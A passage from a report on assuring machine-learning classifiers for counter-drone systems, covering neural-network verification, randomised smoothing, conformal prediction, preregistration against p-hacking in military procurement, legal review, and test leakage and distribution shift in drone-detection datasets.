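The minimum score is 0.9 − 1.8 + 1 = 0.1, at x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.6. The score is therefore positive for every allowed input, which proves that the label can't change. With a limit of 0.15, the property fails because the input (0.85, 0.65) gives a score of −0.1. A verifier would return this input as a counterexample.

In larger networks, some neurons are positive for part of the input range and zero for the rest. The verifier then has to split the problem into cases, and 100 such neurons could produce up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Leading tools avoid most of these combinations by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the inputs, which preserves many of the connections that intervals lose. They split a neuron into cases only when the bounds are too loose.

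### What current verifiers can handle

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. Its main track had 16 sets of problems in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and 24 in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool solves it by proving the property or finding a counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems (94%). The table gives its results on some of the sets.

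| Network | Allowed change | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 300 neurons, 5 inputs | Ranges of positions and speeds | 186 of 186 |
| Estimates of component life from aircraft sensor data | Mostly changes of 5 to 40% in a few inputs | 62 of 62 |
| Indoor object recognition | Camera movements of about 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees | 99 of 100 |
| Large image classifier, 138 million parameters | One pixel up to all pixels | 18 of 18 |
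| Small object detector, 52 by 52 pixels | Small changes to the image | 66 of 72 |
| Image classifiers trained for provable robustness | 1/255 to 8/255 of the brightness range in every pixel | 38 of 60 |
| Small vision transformers | 1/255 in every pixel | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign recognition with two-valued weights | Several sizes of change in every pixel | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |

Tools have improved greatly since the collision-avoidance problems were first attempted, when they took anywhere from seconds to days and some never finished. A network's size alone no longer rules out a proof, and its type and the size of the allowed change to its input matter more.

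Developers can also train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove, but the network then makes more mistakes. On a standard set of small photographs, one competition network labelled 83.5% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness to changes of 2/255 for 66.0%. A network of the same design, trained for changes of 8/255, labelled 57.2% correctly and was provably robust for 35.5%.

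None of the competition's problems involves a radar or radio classifier. But a network that classifies spectrograms can have much the same structure as an image classifier, so the tools should be able to process one of moderate size. The results don't show how large a disturbance the tools could cover on radar data.

A proof also depends on the program that produces it. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) shows that earlier robustness certifiers could declare an output safe when it wasn't, and that an attacker could exploit this. In the competition, Ladner and colleagues penalised one answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from the fourth-placed tool for being wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems and received ten penalties on other sets. The vision-transformer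 problems are a poor test for false proofs because their designers had removed most cases with a known counterexample. A buyer should therefore ask for a second, independent tool to prove the same result.

Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, which can change the sign of a score very close to zero. A proof about a 32-bit network would not automatically apply to a faster 16-bit version, such as the one Belcaid and colleagues made of their camera detector.

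### What a robustness proof means for a radar echo

A limit of ε on the change to each pixel of a spectrogram is easy to write down but corresponds poorly to what happens in the air. It covers many changes that no object could cause, such as raising every second pixel and lowering the rest. It also leaves out ordinary changes that are large in pixel terms. At 35 GHz, a drone that speeds up by 1 metre per second shifts its main echo by about 230 Hz. If each row of the spectrogram is 50 Hz high, the bright line moves by four or five rows. Many pixels then switch between bright and dark, so a proof for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel doesn't cover this shift.

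Engineers can place a model of the signal in front of the classifier and verify the two together. The inputs are then physical quantities such as drone speed, rotor speed and noise level, and a proof would cover stated ranges of them. The competition includes a similar problem, in which a generator distorts images of digits before a classifier labels them, and α,β-CROWN solved all 72 cases. For radar, such a proof would be much more useful than one about pixels, but it would apply to real drones only as far as the signal model is accurate.

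Local robustness means only that the label stays the same near one recording, and that label can still be wrong. For example, a classifier that calls everything "bird" is perfectly robust. Developers therefore have to report the share of test recordings whose label is both correct and provably stable, though even this share describes only the test set.

### Randomised smoothing

Verification tools need access to the network's structure. Randomised smoothing works with any classifier. The method adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If the true probability of the top label is at least p_A, and that of every other label is at most p_B, no disturbance smaller than

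R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the size of a disturbance is the square root of the sum of its squared values. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves this and shows that the radius can't be improved without knowing more about the classifier.

Developers have to estimate p_A from a finite number of copies. If σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels all 1,000 noisy copies of a spectrogram "drone", p_A is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence. With p_B = 1 − p_A, the radius is 0.5 × 2.46, or 1.23. Because p_A is an estimate, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, unlike an exact proof.

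For a radar signal, this measure of size has a physical meaning, because the sum of the squared samples is proportional to the signal's energy. If developers apply smoothing to the raw samples, the certificate covers any added interference below a certain energy, whatever its shape. This suits radio interference better than a limit on each pixel. But if the drone's echo gets stronger, gets weaker or shifts, the change in the signal can easily exceed the energy limit.

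The radius is also small compared with the noise the method adds. For an input with 64 by 64 values, the added noise has a typical size of 0.5 × 64 = 32, while the certified radius is 1.23. The certificate therefore covers only interference with less than 1/600 of the added noise's energy. The gap widens as inputs grow. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) aims to reduce this problem. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions of the method to disturbances that may be larger in some directions than in others.

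This makes the method unattractive for distant drones, because the added noise could bury their already faint rotor echo. The smoothed classifier could then consistently label a drone "bird" and receive a certificate for that wrong label. Developers who use the method need to measure detection again with the noise included, by range and signal-to-noise ratio. They also need to check that they can classify 1,000 noisy copies within the time limit.

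### Conformal prediction and its calibration step

Conformal prediction doesn't examine disturbances at all. It takes an existing classifier and replaces its single label with a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) traces it to work by Vladimir Vovk and collaborators in the 1990s. In the simplest version, developers calibrate the classifier as follows:

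1. They set aside labelled examples that the classifier has not seen in training, say 999 tracks.
2. For each track, they calculate an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label.
3. They sort the scores and take the 950th smallest as the cut-off. In general, for n examples and an allowed error of α, this is number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new track, they include every label whose own error score is no higher than the cut-off.

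Suppose the cut-off is 0.7, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.3. A track with probabilities of 0.60 for "drone", 0.35 for "bird" and 0.05 for "other" gets the set {drone, bird}. A track with 0.90 for "drone" gets {drone}.

If the new track comes from the same source as the 999 others, its error score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is among the lowest 950 is at least 95%. This guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor and its probabilities are badly calibrated, though the sets will be larger. The only assumption is exchangeability, which means that the order of the tracks, old and new, carries no information.

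*Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023) tested the method on a camera system that draws boxes around signals beside a railway line. Only 10.6% of the original boxes covered the whole signal. After calibration for 90% coverage, the two versions of the method reached 92.1% and 89.4%. However, these figures include only the signals that the system detected, so a system that missed half of all signals could have the same coverage.

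### How 95% coverage can hide a total failure

The 95% is an average over all tracks, so errors can concentrate in one class. For example, a set of 1,000 tracks might contain 950 from birds and other objects and 50 from drones.

| Class | Tracks | Sets that contain the right label |
|---|---|---|
| Birds and other objects | 950 | 950 |
| Drones | 50 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 (95%) |

The method has met its guarantee exactly, even though the system has failed on every drone. Overall coverage therefore has the same weakness as overall accuracy.

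Developers can remedy this by calibrating each class separately, as *Calibrating gravitational-wave search algorithms with conformal prediction* (2024) recommends after finding the same weakness. The guarantee then holds for drones as a class. Developers need at least 19 independent drone examples for a 95% guarantee, because the formula gives no usable cut-off with fewer. Repeated updates from one flight don't count as independent. Errors can still concentrate within the class, for example on fixed-wing drones if most calibration flights used quadcopters, so developers may have to calibrate by drone type as well.

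High coverage can also be useless. If the classifier can hardly distinguish drones from birds, nearly every track gets the set {drone, bird}, and the operator learns nothing. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Limited False Positives* (2022) describes a method that gives up some coverage to limit the number of wrong labels. A requirement for conformal prediction should specify coverage for each class and the share of tracks that receive a single label.

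### A false-alarm guarantee for a classifier

Related methods can give a buyer a guarantee for the classifier that is close to the radar engineer's. Developers set the alarm threshold directly from the classifier's scores on examples that contain no target. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) uses such a method to keep a false-alarm rate below a chosen level with a chosen probability. The same approach can limit the rate of misses, and *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) applies it to camera-based fire alarms.

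The airbase in the earlier example could tolerate false alarms on 0.02% of its non-drone tracks, or two a day. Its engineers could record 15,000 such tracks, find the highest drone score among them and set the threshold just above it. If the true false-alarm rate were still above 0.02%, the chance that none of the 15,000 tracks scored above the threshold would be less than 0.9998^15,000, or about 5%. The engineers could therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.02%, without modeling noise or birds.

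The assumption is weak. At 10,000 tracks a day, the recording would take only a day and a half, and those tracks might come from a few flocks and one roof fan, so they would be far from 15,000 independent examples. A recording from January would also not be exchangeable with tracks from the spring migration. The engineers would do better to collect tracks over many days and seasons, and set a new threshold whenever the classifier or the site changes. They also have to measure detection at the threshold they set.

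A guarantee on missed drones needs recordings of drones like those that will appear, and a base can't record drones that an opponent has yet to build. For false alarms, the site produces thousands of relevant examples a day, so a buyer can reasonably demand a statistical guarantee, along with the dates of the recordings and a count of false alarms on later days as a check. The buyer can also ask for a proof that the exact version going into service withstands small disturbances to its input. The contract should state the size of the disturbance covered in physical units, because "certified robust" could otherwise refer to a change of 1/255 per pixel.

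## The case for disclosure and preregistration

A supplier usually chooses which recordings, metrics and model versions go into the performance figures that a buyer sees. If the supplier reports only the favourable combinations, the figures will overstate performance even if every calculation is correct. Researchers call this p-hacking, which in machine learning means adjusting data, metrics or trials, deliberately or not, until the reported performance looks good enough.

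In *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing*, Janssens and Middeldorp (2026) treat p-hacking as a central threat to counter-drone systems. They write that "what is important is that the accuracy rate is trustworthy", not the accuracy in itself. On this view, a trustworthy figure of 75% is more useful than a doubtful 90%, because a commander can plan around a known weakness.

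Their argument is mainly legal. The rule of law requires transparency and contestability, meaning that people can see the basis of a decision and challenge it. A commander in action can't check a model's outputs and, they argue, has to trust them blindly, so the scrutiny has to come earlier, during development and purchase. After a failure, several errors may have combined so that nobody can tell where the first one occurred, and a military court could then blame an officer for a developer's error. Janssens and Middeldorp therefore make the government or coalition that buys the system responsible for preventing p-hacking.

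### Hildebrandt's proposal

*Preregistration of machine learning research design* (Hildebrandt, 2018) proposes preregistration as a remedy for selective reporting. In a common definition of machine learning, a program improves at a task with experience, as measured by a performance metric P, which the developer chooses. If one metric gives 67% and another gives 98%, writes the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, the temptation to report only the second is "formidable". She calls this P-hacking, with a capital P for the performance metric.

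She also warns that a model can fit its data and still be wrong about the world. One model for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk. They were actually at high risk, but fewer of them died because hospitals monitored them so closely. Researchers noticed the error because they could see which factors the model used. It might have stayed hidden in a neural network.

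Hildebrandt proposed that anyone who puts a machine-learning application on the market should first register the research design behind it, and then register any later updates. She suggested the EU's Machinery Directive as a legal basis, but that directive excludes machinery specially designed for military or police use. Janssens and Middeldorp propose making registration part of military research and procurement instead.

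### The scenario method and its two cases

Janssens and Middeldorp derive their requirements in four steps.

1. Analysts look for a capability gap, something that current equipment can't do and a new technology might. They search along a seven-step "kill chain" that runs from preventing drone threats to analysing an engagement afterwards. Machine learning can help with detection, tracking, and classification and identification.
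2. They write a scenario that specifies the threat, weather, landscape, people involved and legal setting. The use of force in it is lawful by design, so the discussion can concentrate on violations that nobody intends.
3. Lawyers, engineers and military users derive requirements from the scenario. They draw on a framework for responsible AI, such as NATO's principles, and on a technical method such as MLOps, a set of practices for building, releasing and monitoring models.
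4. They check the requirements and write them into policies, standards, research programmes or procurement rules.

The paper then applies the method to a recurrent neural network that detects small drones against ground clutter, modelled on the one by Wu, Wang and Peng. In the civil case, a start-up wins a tender because its detector scores best in urban and rural tests. The start-up has trained and validated the detector only on fixed-wing drones and does not disclose this. After a terrorist threat, a security officer relies on the detector to protect a large event in a city. Earlier attackers used fixed-wing drones, but these attackers use a rotary-wing one. The radar misses it, and they disrupt the event.

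In the military case, a buyer making an urgent, confidential purchase asks for an accuracy of at least 85%, and the supplier delivers a detector that meets the threshold. When the buyer later asks to see the research design, the supplier refuses, citing trade secrets. The buyer doesn't know that the training data came only from clear skies and dry ground, or that an employee manipulated the data to reach 85%. During a hailstorm, the radar triggers too early. The commander responds at the wrong moment and has no time to reload, and the attackers destroy the base.

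Both cases are invented. Janssens and Middeldorp built no detector and did not measure whether registration reduces errors, so the cases illustrate how a failure could happen but not how common such failures are.

"P-hacking" is also a loose description of the civil case. The start-up may have calculated its score honestly, but it left the drone types out of the stated conditions. A count of recordings by drone type would have revealed the gap, as would testing rotary-wing and fixed-wing drones separately, which the airbase requirement calls for. The military case combines two faults. Even without the manipulation, a detector trained only in good weather could have failed in hail, so the buyer needed the weather records as much as an honest score.

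### How the best of 20 versions reaches 85%

Suppose a supplier trains 20 versions of a track classifier, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and scores them all on 200 tracks. If the errors are independent, each score has a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 2.8 percentage points.

The highest of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best version is expected to score

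80 + 1.87 × 2.8 ≈ 85%.

Any single version has about a 4% chance of scoring 85% or more, but the chance that at least one of the 20 versions does so is nearly 60%. The supplier can then truthfully report that the chosen version scored 85%, although it would average 80% on new tracks. Choosing the version with the best score is normal practice, but it is a mistake to report that score as if it came from a separate test.

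With 100 versions, the expected best score rises to about 87%. Larger test sets help, and with 20 versions and 2,000 independent tracks the expected best score falls to about 82%. Versions trained on similar data also tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the gain. If the correlation between their scores were 0.5, the best of 20 would gain just under four points instead of five.

The choice of metric can matter even more than the choice of version. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment on predicting reposts of social-media messages. A model that predicted whether a message would get at least ten reposts was right nearly 100% of the time, because few messages get that many. On the same data, a model that predicted the number of reposts explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could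 publish only the first result.

There is good evidence that AI companies select results this way. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots based on users' votes. The organisers let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score, and Meta tested 27 before it released its Llama 4 models. To measure the effect of luck, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, but others can easily repeat their test with identical copies.

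Yann LeCun was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist when he spoke about Llama 4, a project he had little to do with. He said the team had also used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. The airbase requirements guard against this because one version of the classifier has to meet all seven.

### What a procurement preregistration would contain

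In preregistration, researchers record their hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before they collect data. Readers can then tell apart predictions and patterns the researchers found afterwards. Medicine adopted the practice early, and ClinicalTrials.gov, a US register that opened in 2000, now has more than half a million entries, according to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026).

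Hofman and colleagues adapted preregistration to predictive models with a two-part form. Developers complete the first part before training and the second after they have chosen a final model but before they test it. In between, they can experiment as much as they like. The table shows the form with illustrative entries for the airbase's radar classifier.

| When | What goes on file | Example |
|---|---|---|
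| Before training | Intended use and operating conditions | Drones of 0.9 to 10 kg within 3 km; rain up to 5 mm an hour |
| Before training | Sources of data, counts by drone type and weather, rules for labelling and exclusion, known gaps | 400 quadcopter flights, 30 fixed-wing flights, none in hail |
| Before training | Metrics with formulas, units and thresholds | No more than two false alarms a day at 10,000 tracks a day |
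| Before training | Test plan, including reasons for discarding a flight and the number of attempts | Discard a flight only if the position logger fails; two attempts |
| Before the test | Hash of the model and its settings | One version and one decision threshold for all requirements |
| Before the test | Number of versions scored, and every change to the plan | 20 versions scored on the supplier's own 200 tracks |
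| After the test | All results, including failures, and each later update | First attempt failed on fixed-wing drones |

Many buyers will want a product whose model is already trained, so the supplier can't register a plan before training. The supplier can still file the development history, and the buyer can fix the metrics and test plan before the test. As *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out, the plan offers protection only if it is filed before the test data exist. A supplier who already has the recordings can try several plans and register the one that works best.

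Janssens and Middeldorp don't specify who would hold the register. The supplier wants to make the sale and the purchasing team wants its project to succeed, so neither is a good choice. A government test centre or defence laboratory outside the project could time-stamp each entry and control access. Testers, legal reviewers, accident investigators and courts would need to be able to read the register.

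### Sealed test sets and independent evaluators

Some machine-learning competitions already use secret test data. The organiser publishes examples for training but keeps the correct answers for the test examples, so that competitors can't fit their models to them. For a counter-drone classifier, an independent evaluator could do the following:

1. After the plan is on file, the evaluator records flights and ordinary traffic with the supplier's radar, using sites and drones that the supplier doesn't know about.
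2. The evaluator labels the tracks from the drones' position loggers and from checks of the other objects, then locks the recordings away.
3. The supplier delivers one final version. The evaluator compares its hash with the register and runs it on a computer with no outside connection.
4. The evaluator calculates the registered metrics and files every result, whether or not the component passed.

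The evaluator never shows the supplier the recordings and doesn't need to see the model's code. The main drawback is that a classifier usually works only with signals from its own type of radar, so the evaluator may have to make new recordings for each product. The sealed test also doesn't cover the display or the operator, so the buyer still needs field trials.

Repeated attempts bring back the best-of-20 problem. Suppose a test with 95% confidence has a 5% chance of passing a component that falls just short of the threshold. Over 20 attempts, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Using new recordings for each attempt would stop the supplier from learning the test set but would not reduce this figure, because these passes are due to luck alone. With three attempts, the chance is still 14%. A buyer who wants to allow three attempts and keep the overall risk at 5% should require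 about 98.3% confidence in each. Singh and colleagues recommend similar rules for Chatbot Arena, including a limit on the number of private versions and a ban on withdrawing scores.

### Trade secrets, classified data and urgent work

A supplier can register a design without publishing it, because existing registries let researchers file a time-stamped plan and keep it private until they choose to release it. Hofman and colleagues suggest this as an answer to the fear that rivals will copy ideas. The supplier can also disclose how many recordings it has of each drone type and how many versions it scored, while keeping the recordings and the model's weights private. Trade secrecy is therefore a good reason to restrict who reads the file, but it doesn't justify having no file. The buyer in the military case asked only after the purchase, when it was too late.

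Classified data are a harder problem. The register, like the logs kept for traceability, would show what the component might miss, so the armed force would have to classify much of it. Only cleared reviewers and judges could then contest the figures, and an accused officer's lawyer might need a clearance too. This is much weaker than the open contestability Hildebrandt had in mind, but a court could still establish whether the supplier had misdescribed the component or the commander had used it outside its registered conditions.

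Registration can also lengthen projects and add stress, although researchers who have tried it still recommend it overall, according to *Reproducibility* (2025). Publication venues for AI research don't require it, so few suppliers are likely to have much practice with it. When Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students use their form, several had trouble committing to details such as how to fill in missing data. One student later found a better method but kept to the original plan.

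A unit that needs a new model within days shouldn't have to stick to a worse plan. The second part of the form allows changes as long as developers record them before the test. For an urgent update, a single page could list the new version's hash, the added recordings and the tests the evaluator will repeat. If there is no time for any test, the entry should at least record that the unit is using an untested version and who approved it.

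### What registration does about fraud

An employee who manipulates data can also file a false registration. One of the students pointed out that a researcher could register a plan and then deviate from it unnoticed. Janssens and Middeldorp warn that one person can p-hack and that this is very difficult or even impossible to discover afterwards.

An independent test can show that a reported score is wrong, even though investigators may never find out how someone inflated it. On 2,000 new independent tracks, a classifier with a true accuracy of 80% would almost never score 85%, because the gap is more than five standard deviations. In the military case, a sealed test in the expected weather would have done more to protect the base than a registration that the supplier filled in alone.

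Registration is more useful against honest mistakes. Hofman and colleagues asked the students what they would do if the test result was lower than expected, and three of the six described going back to the test data, even though they had just used a form designed to prevent this. People can evidently break the rule without seeing anything wrong, which is another reason for someone else to hold the test set.

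A supplier can also register a bad plan and follow it faithfully. If the contract requires only 85% accuracy and drones are rare, a detector that never reports a drone can meet the requirement, even when the plan was registered honestly.

### Evidence from other sciences

In medicine, *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large US trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was preregistered, and 17 (57%) reported a benefit on their main outcome. All 25 published later were preregistered, and only two (8%) reported a benefit on theirs. Twelve of those 25 found a positive effect on another measure, and without preregistration their researchers might have presented that measure as the main one.

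This is a comparison of two periods, not an experiment. There were other changes around 2000, including a decline in approvals of new heart drugs, so registration probably doesn't account for the whole drop.

The evidence from economics is less encouraging. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) analysed 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading journals. It found no evidence that registration alone reduced p-hacking, because many entries contained too little detail to constrain the researchers. Where researchers had also filed a detailed analysis plan, the results were consistent with less p-hacking. This suggests that a register entry for a counter-drone purchase reading "accuracy of at least 85% on representative data" would achieve very little.

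Enforcement is also weak. *Registration and primary outcome reporting in behavioral health trials* (Taylor and Gorman, 2022) summarises studies which found that between one third and two thirds of registered clinical trials were registered only after they had started. *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research* notes that psychologists often fail to report deviations from their plans adequately. A military buyer can enforce the rules more easily than a journal, because it can withhold payment until the evaluator has compared the results with the preregistration file.

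Small samples remain a problem even with perfect compliance. Statistically significant findings can fail to replicate without any p-hacking, according to *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026), and larger samples make replication more likely. A registered test of one classifier on 200 tracks is free of selection, but its score can easily be three points too high or too low.

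These studies support filing detailed plans early and having someone independent check them. But none of the studies concerns machine-learning procurement, so they can't show how much such plans would improve counter-drone systems.

### Distinction and legal review

Janssens and Middeldorp make a more controversial claim about distinction, the rule in international humanitarian law that parties to a conflict must distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects. They argue that developers shouldn't have to prove, without any context, that a machine-learning application can make this distinction, because such a requirement can stop useful projects and give a false sense of compliance with the law.

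They are largely right for a sensing component. A farmer and an army can fly the same model of quadcopter, with the same radar echo. Whether a drone is a lawful target depends partly on how someone is using it, so testers couldn't verify a bare requirement to "distinguish civilian from military drones".

But a commander can't apply the rule without knowing how often the component mistakes a helicopter or a civilian drone for something else. Engineers can set a limit on these errors as a requirement for a stated use. For example, the classifier might have to label no more than one in 10,000 tracks from crewed aircraft as drones. Testers would need about 30,000 independent tracks without an error to show this with 95% confidence, so the buyer would probably want transponder checks as well. The context that Janssens and Middeldorp ask for should lead to such requirements, which developers need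 before they collect data.

Their method also begins with a capability gap because they want to encourage innovation rather than stop it. That makes it more important that someone else has the authority to reject the system. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, offers an opportunity to give someone that authority. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews new weapons under its own policy.

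It is debatable whether a sensor that only gives warnings counts as a means of warfare. But if its label helps direct an interceptor, the review of that weapon should cover the classifier too. Reviewers can ask for the intended use, the operating conditions, the error rates for crewed aircraft and civilian drones, the results of every sealed test, and a list of changes that would require a new review. The duty to review belongs to the state, so a supplier's trade secrets don't remove it. A state that buys a component without access to this evidence may be unable to review it properly.

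Article 36 sets no accuracy threshold, prescribes no procedure and does not require states to publish their reviews. The reviewers also usually work for the government that wants the weapon. A review can therefore benefit from a preregistration but can't guarantee that one exists.

The EU's AI Act doesn't fill the gap, because it exempts AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the organisation involved is public or private. But many counter-drone products also have civil customers. If a supplier sells the same classifier to a police force, the act would probably apply to that use.

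The obligations then depend on whether the use counts as high-risk. For high-risk systems, the act's requirements include data governance, technical documentation, logging and declared levels of accuracy, but not preregistration. A military buyer can ask for any documentation the supplier has prepared for civil customers, but has to check that the documents describe the same version of the system and cover the conditions at its own base.

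## Whether test results hold for new drones, sites and opponents

An accurate police test report on a classifier can still be a poor guide to its performance at an airbase. The base may have different birds and radio traffic, and in a year it may face drones that didn't exist at the time of the test. These are examples of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build or test a model and the data it receives in use.

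Field trials and certified development both assume that test conditions represent the conditions in service. Supporters of trials would make that assumption safer by flying more drones in more places, while supporters of process assurance would check the data against a list of operating conditions. Those who favour mathematical guarantees would state the assumption explicitly, and advocates of disclosure would ask who chose the test and how. Recent experiments show that scores can fall sharply when conditions change, and that some high scores came from tests that were too easy.

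### Recordings split between training and test sets

Developers usually cut long recordings into short segments. Suppose they cut a two-minute flight into 120 one-second segments and put a random fifth of them in the test set. Nearly every test segment then has a neighbour in the training set from a second earlier or later, with the same drone, distance and background. A classifier can score well by recognising the flight instead of the drone. This is a form of data leakage, in which information from the test set reaches the model during training.

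Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, measured the effect in a simulation of two drone types. Each segment is a list of 20 numbers,

x = m + ν + ε,

where m depends on the drone type, ν on the recording (for example, on the radio channel and nearby Wi-Fi) and ε is random noise. The drone types differ in only one of the 20 numbers, and the recording affects only the other 19. On a new recording, no classifier can be right more than about 65% of the time.

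With eight recordings of each type and no recording effect, the classifier scored 63% when Shulman split the segments at random and 62% when he held out whole recordings. With a recording effect twice as strong as the noise, it scored 99.5% with the random split but 51.5%, about the same as guessing, with whole recordings held out.

This happens because a few recordings are easy to memorise. A linear classifier can generally fit any set of labels without error if there are no more recordings than numbers that vary between them. The simulation had 16 recordings and 19 such numbers. According to a theorem by T. M. Cover that Shulman uses, the chance of a perfect fit would still be one in two with 38 recordings. More flexible classifiers can memorise even more. Using 64 recordings in the simulation lowered the inflated score only to 97%, so a larger dataset still needs to be split properly.

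Shulman then tested DroneRF, a public dataset of radio signals from three drones. He counts only ten independent recordings in it, although Rawat and colleagues list 227. Four come from each of two drones, one comes from the third, and one was made without a drone. He trained a classifier to distinguish the two drones that had four recordings each. Its F1 score, averaged over the two drones, was 0.74 with a random split and 0.46, about the level of guessing, when whole recordings were held out.

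The preprint gives 0.52 in another analysis of what seems to be the same split and doesn't explain the difference. Its confidence interval for the lower score, 0.44 to 0.47, is also too narrow. The calculation treats segments from one recording as independent, which is the mistake the preprint warns against. Eight recordings are too few to measure the true score precisely, but both figures are far below 0.74, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the random split inflated the score.

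Detection is harder to check because DroneRF has only one drone-free recording, so the drone-free segments for both training and testing must come from it. Rawat and colleagues list a two-class accuracy of 99.7% for the dataset, but that figure doesn't measure how the detector would perform against a new background.

A reviewer could find this fault in the development records without test flights, as with the mismatched sound collections in *DroneShield-AI*, which supports both process assurance and disclosure. Shulman recommends publishing the scores from both kinds of split and the number of independent recordings of each drone. Some datasets make this impossible. For example, one widely used radio benchmark consists of segments with no record of their origin.

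### Other ways a test can be too easy

A test without leakage can still give a misleading score if most of the signals are strong. Ahmad and colleagues note that published results for radar classifiers often come from tests with high signal-to-noise ratios.

A detector's average detection rate can depend heavily on how far away the drones in the test are. *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation* (Reuter, Ohlenbusch and Rollwage, 2026) reports results for an acoustic detector developed at the Fraunhofer Institute for Digital Media Technology. With its threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of one-second segments, the detector detected 99% of drone segments recorded within 50 metres, 81% at 50 to 100 metres, 52% at 100 to 150 metres and 3% at 150 to 200 metres. Its average would be about 90% in a test with equal time in the two nearest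 bands, but about 59% with equal time in all four.

Testing against the background sound of a single site can also mislead. At the same threshold, the Fraunhofer detector raised false alarms on 1.0% of segments from a collection of traffic sounds, 2.5% from a varied collection of everyday sounds, 16.2% from chainsaws and 16.8% from washing machines. A rate of 1% would mean 36 false segments an hour, and 16.8% would mean about 600. A threshold set on one site's background can therefore work well at similar sites but fail near a single unfamiliar machine. The statistical guarantees described earlier do not cover such a machine, because they hold only if new sounds come from the same source as the old ones.

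Training on only a few drone types causes a similar problem, because the classifier may learn features that those drones happen to share. The start-up that trained its detector only on fixed-wing drones is an example.

Ahmad and colleagues consider simulated data potentially critical for training, because nobody can record every combination of drone, angle, speed and clutter. One acoustic study in the review by Rawat and colleagues found that synthetic sounds improved the detection of unfamiliar drones. But a simulator contains only the effects that its programmers thought of, so it is a weak basis for a final test. Programmers can at least make the test harder. *EchoHawk* (Shulman, 2026) simulates ground vehicles whose low-frequency sounds overlap with those of drones, so that a detector can't succeed just by separating drones from very different noises.

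### Experiments with new places, seasons and equipment

The most relevant evidence for armed forces comes from Ukraine. In *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios*, Vilhurin, Sydorskyi and Shevtsov (2026) trained detectors on recordings from field tests outside combat zones, tuned them on winter recordings from both field tests and combat zones, and tested them on spring recordings from new locations in combat zones. The targets were small drones, including racing-style attack drones and DJI Mavics, recorded by microphones about a metre above the ground. All clips from one continuous recording stayed in the same set, which rules out the kind of leakage Shulman describes.

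An existing model from Zvook, the Ukrainian company that supplied the data, detected 93.7% of nine-second drone clips in the winter set and 59.9% in the spring set. The best new model, which combines two networks, detected 97.0% in winter and 73.9% in spring. Its precision implies about 150 false alarms in 130 hours of spring recordings that contained no small drone, or a little over one an hour.

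The winter scores were probably somewhat too high, because the team had used the winter set to choose settings and model versions. All three researchers are affiliated with Zvook, but this gives them little reason to exaggerate the fall in their own model's score. The spring set differed from the winter set in season, location and type of site, so the team couldn't measure how much each change contributed to the fall. The background noise had changed much more than the drone sounds. In a basic version of the model, the separation between winter and spring clips was 0.39 for background noise and 0.01 for drones, on a scale from 0 (the clips overlap completely inside the network) to 1 (they are fully separate).

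When the team mixed background noise into the training clips, the F1 score fell from 96.2% to 83.2% on the winter set but rose from 59.7% to 75.6% on the spring set. A developer with only the winter set would have rejected the change that helped most. A much larger training set, with about ten times as many small-drone clips, raised the combined model's spring score only from 81.1% to 82.2%, so more recordings of the same kind were a poor substitute for recordings from different conditions.

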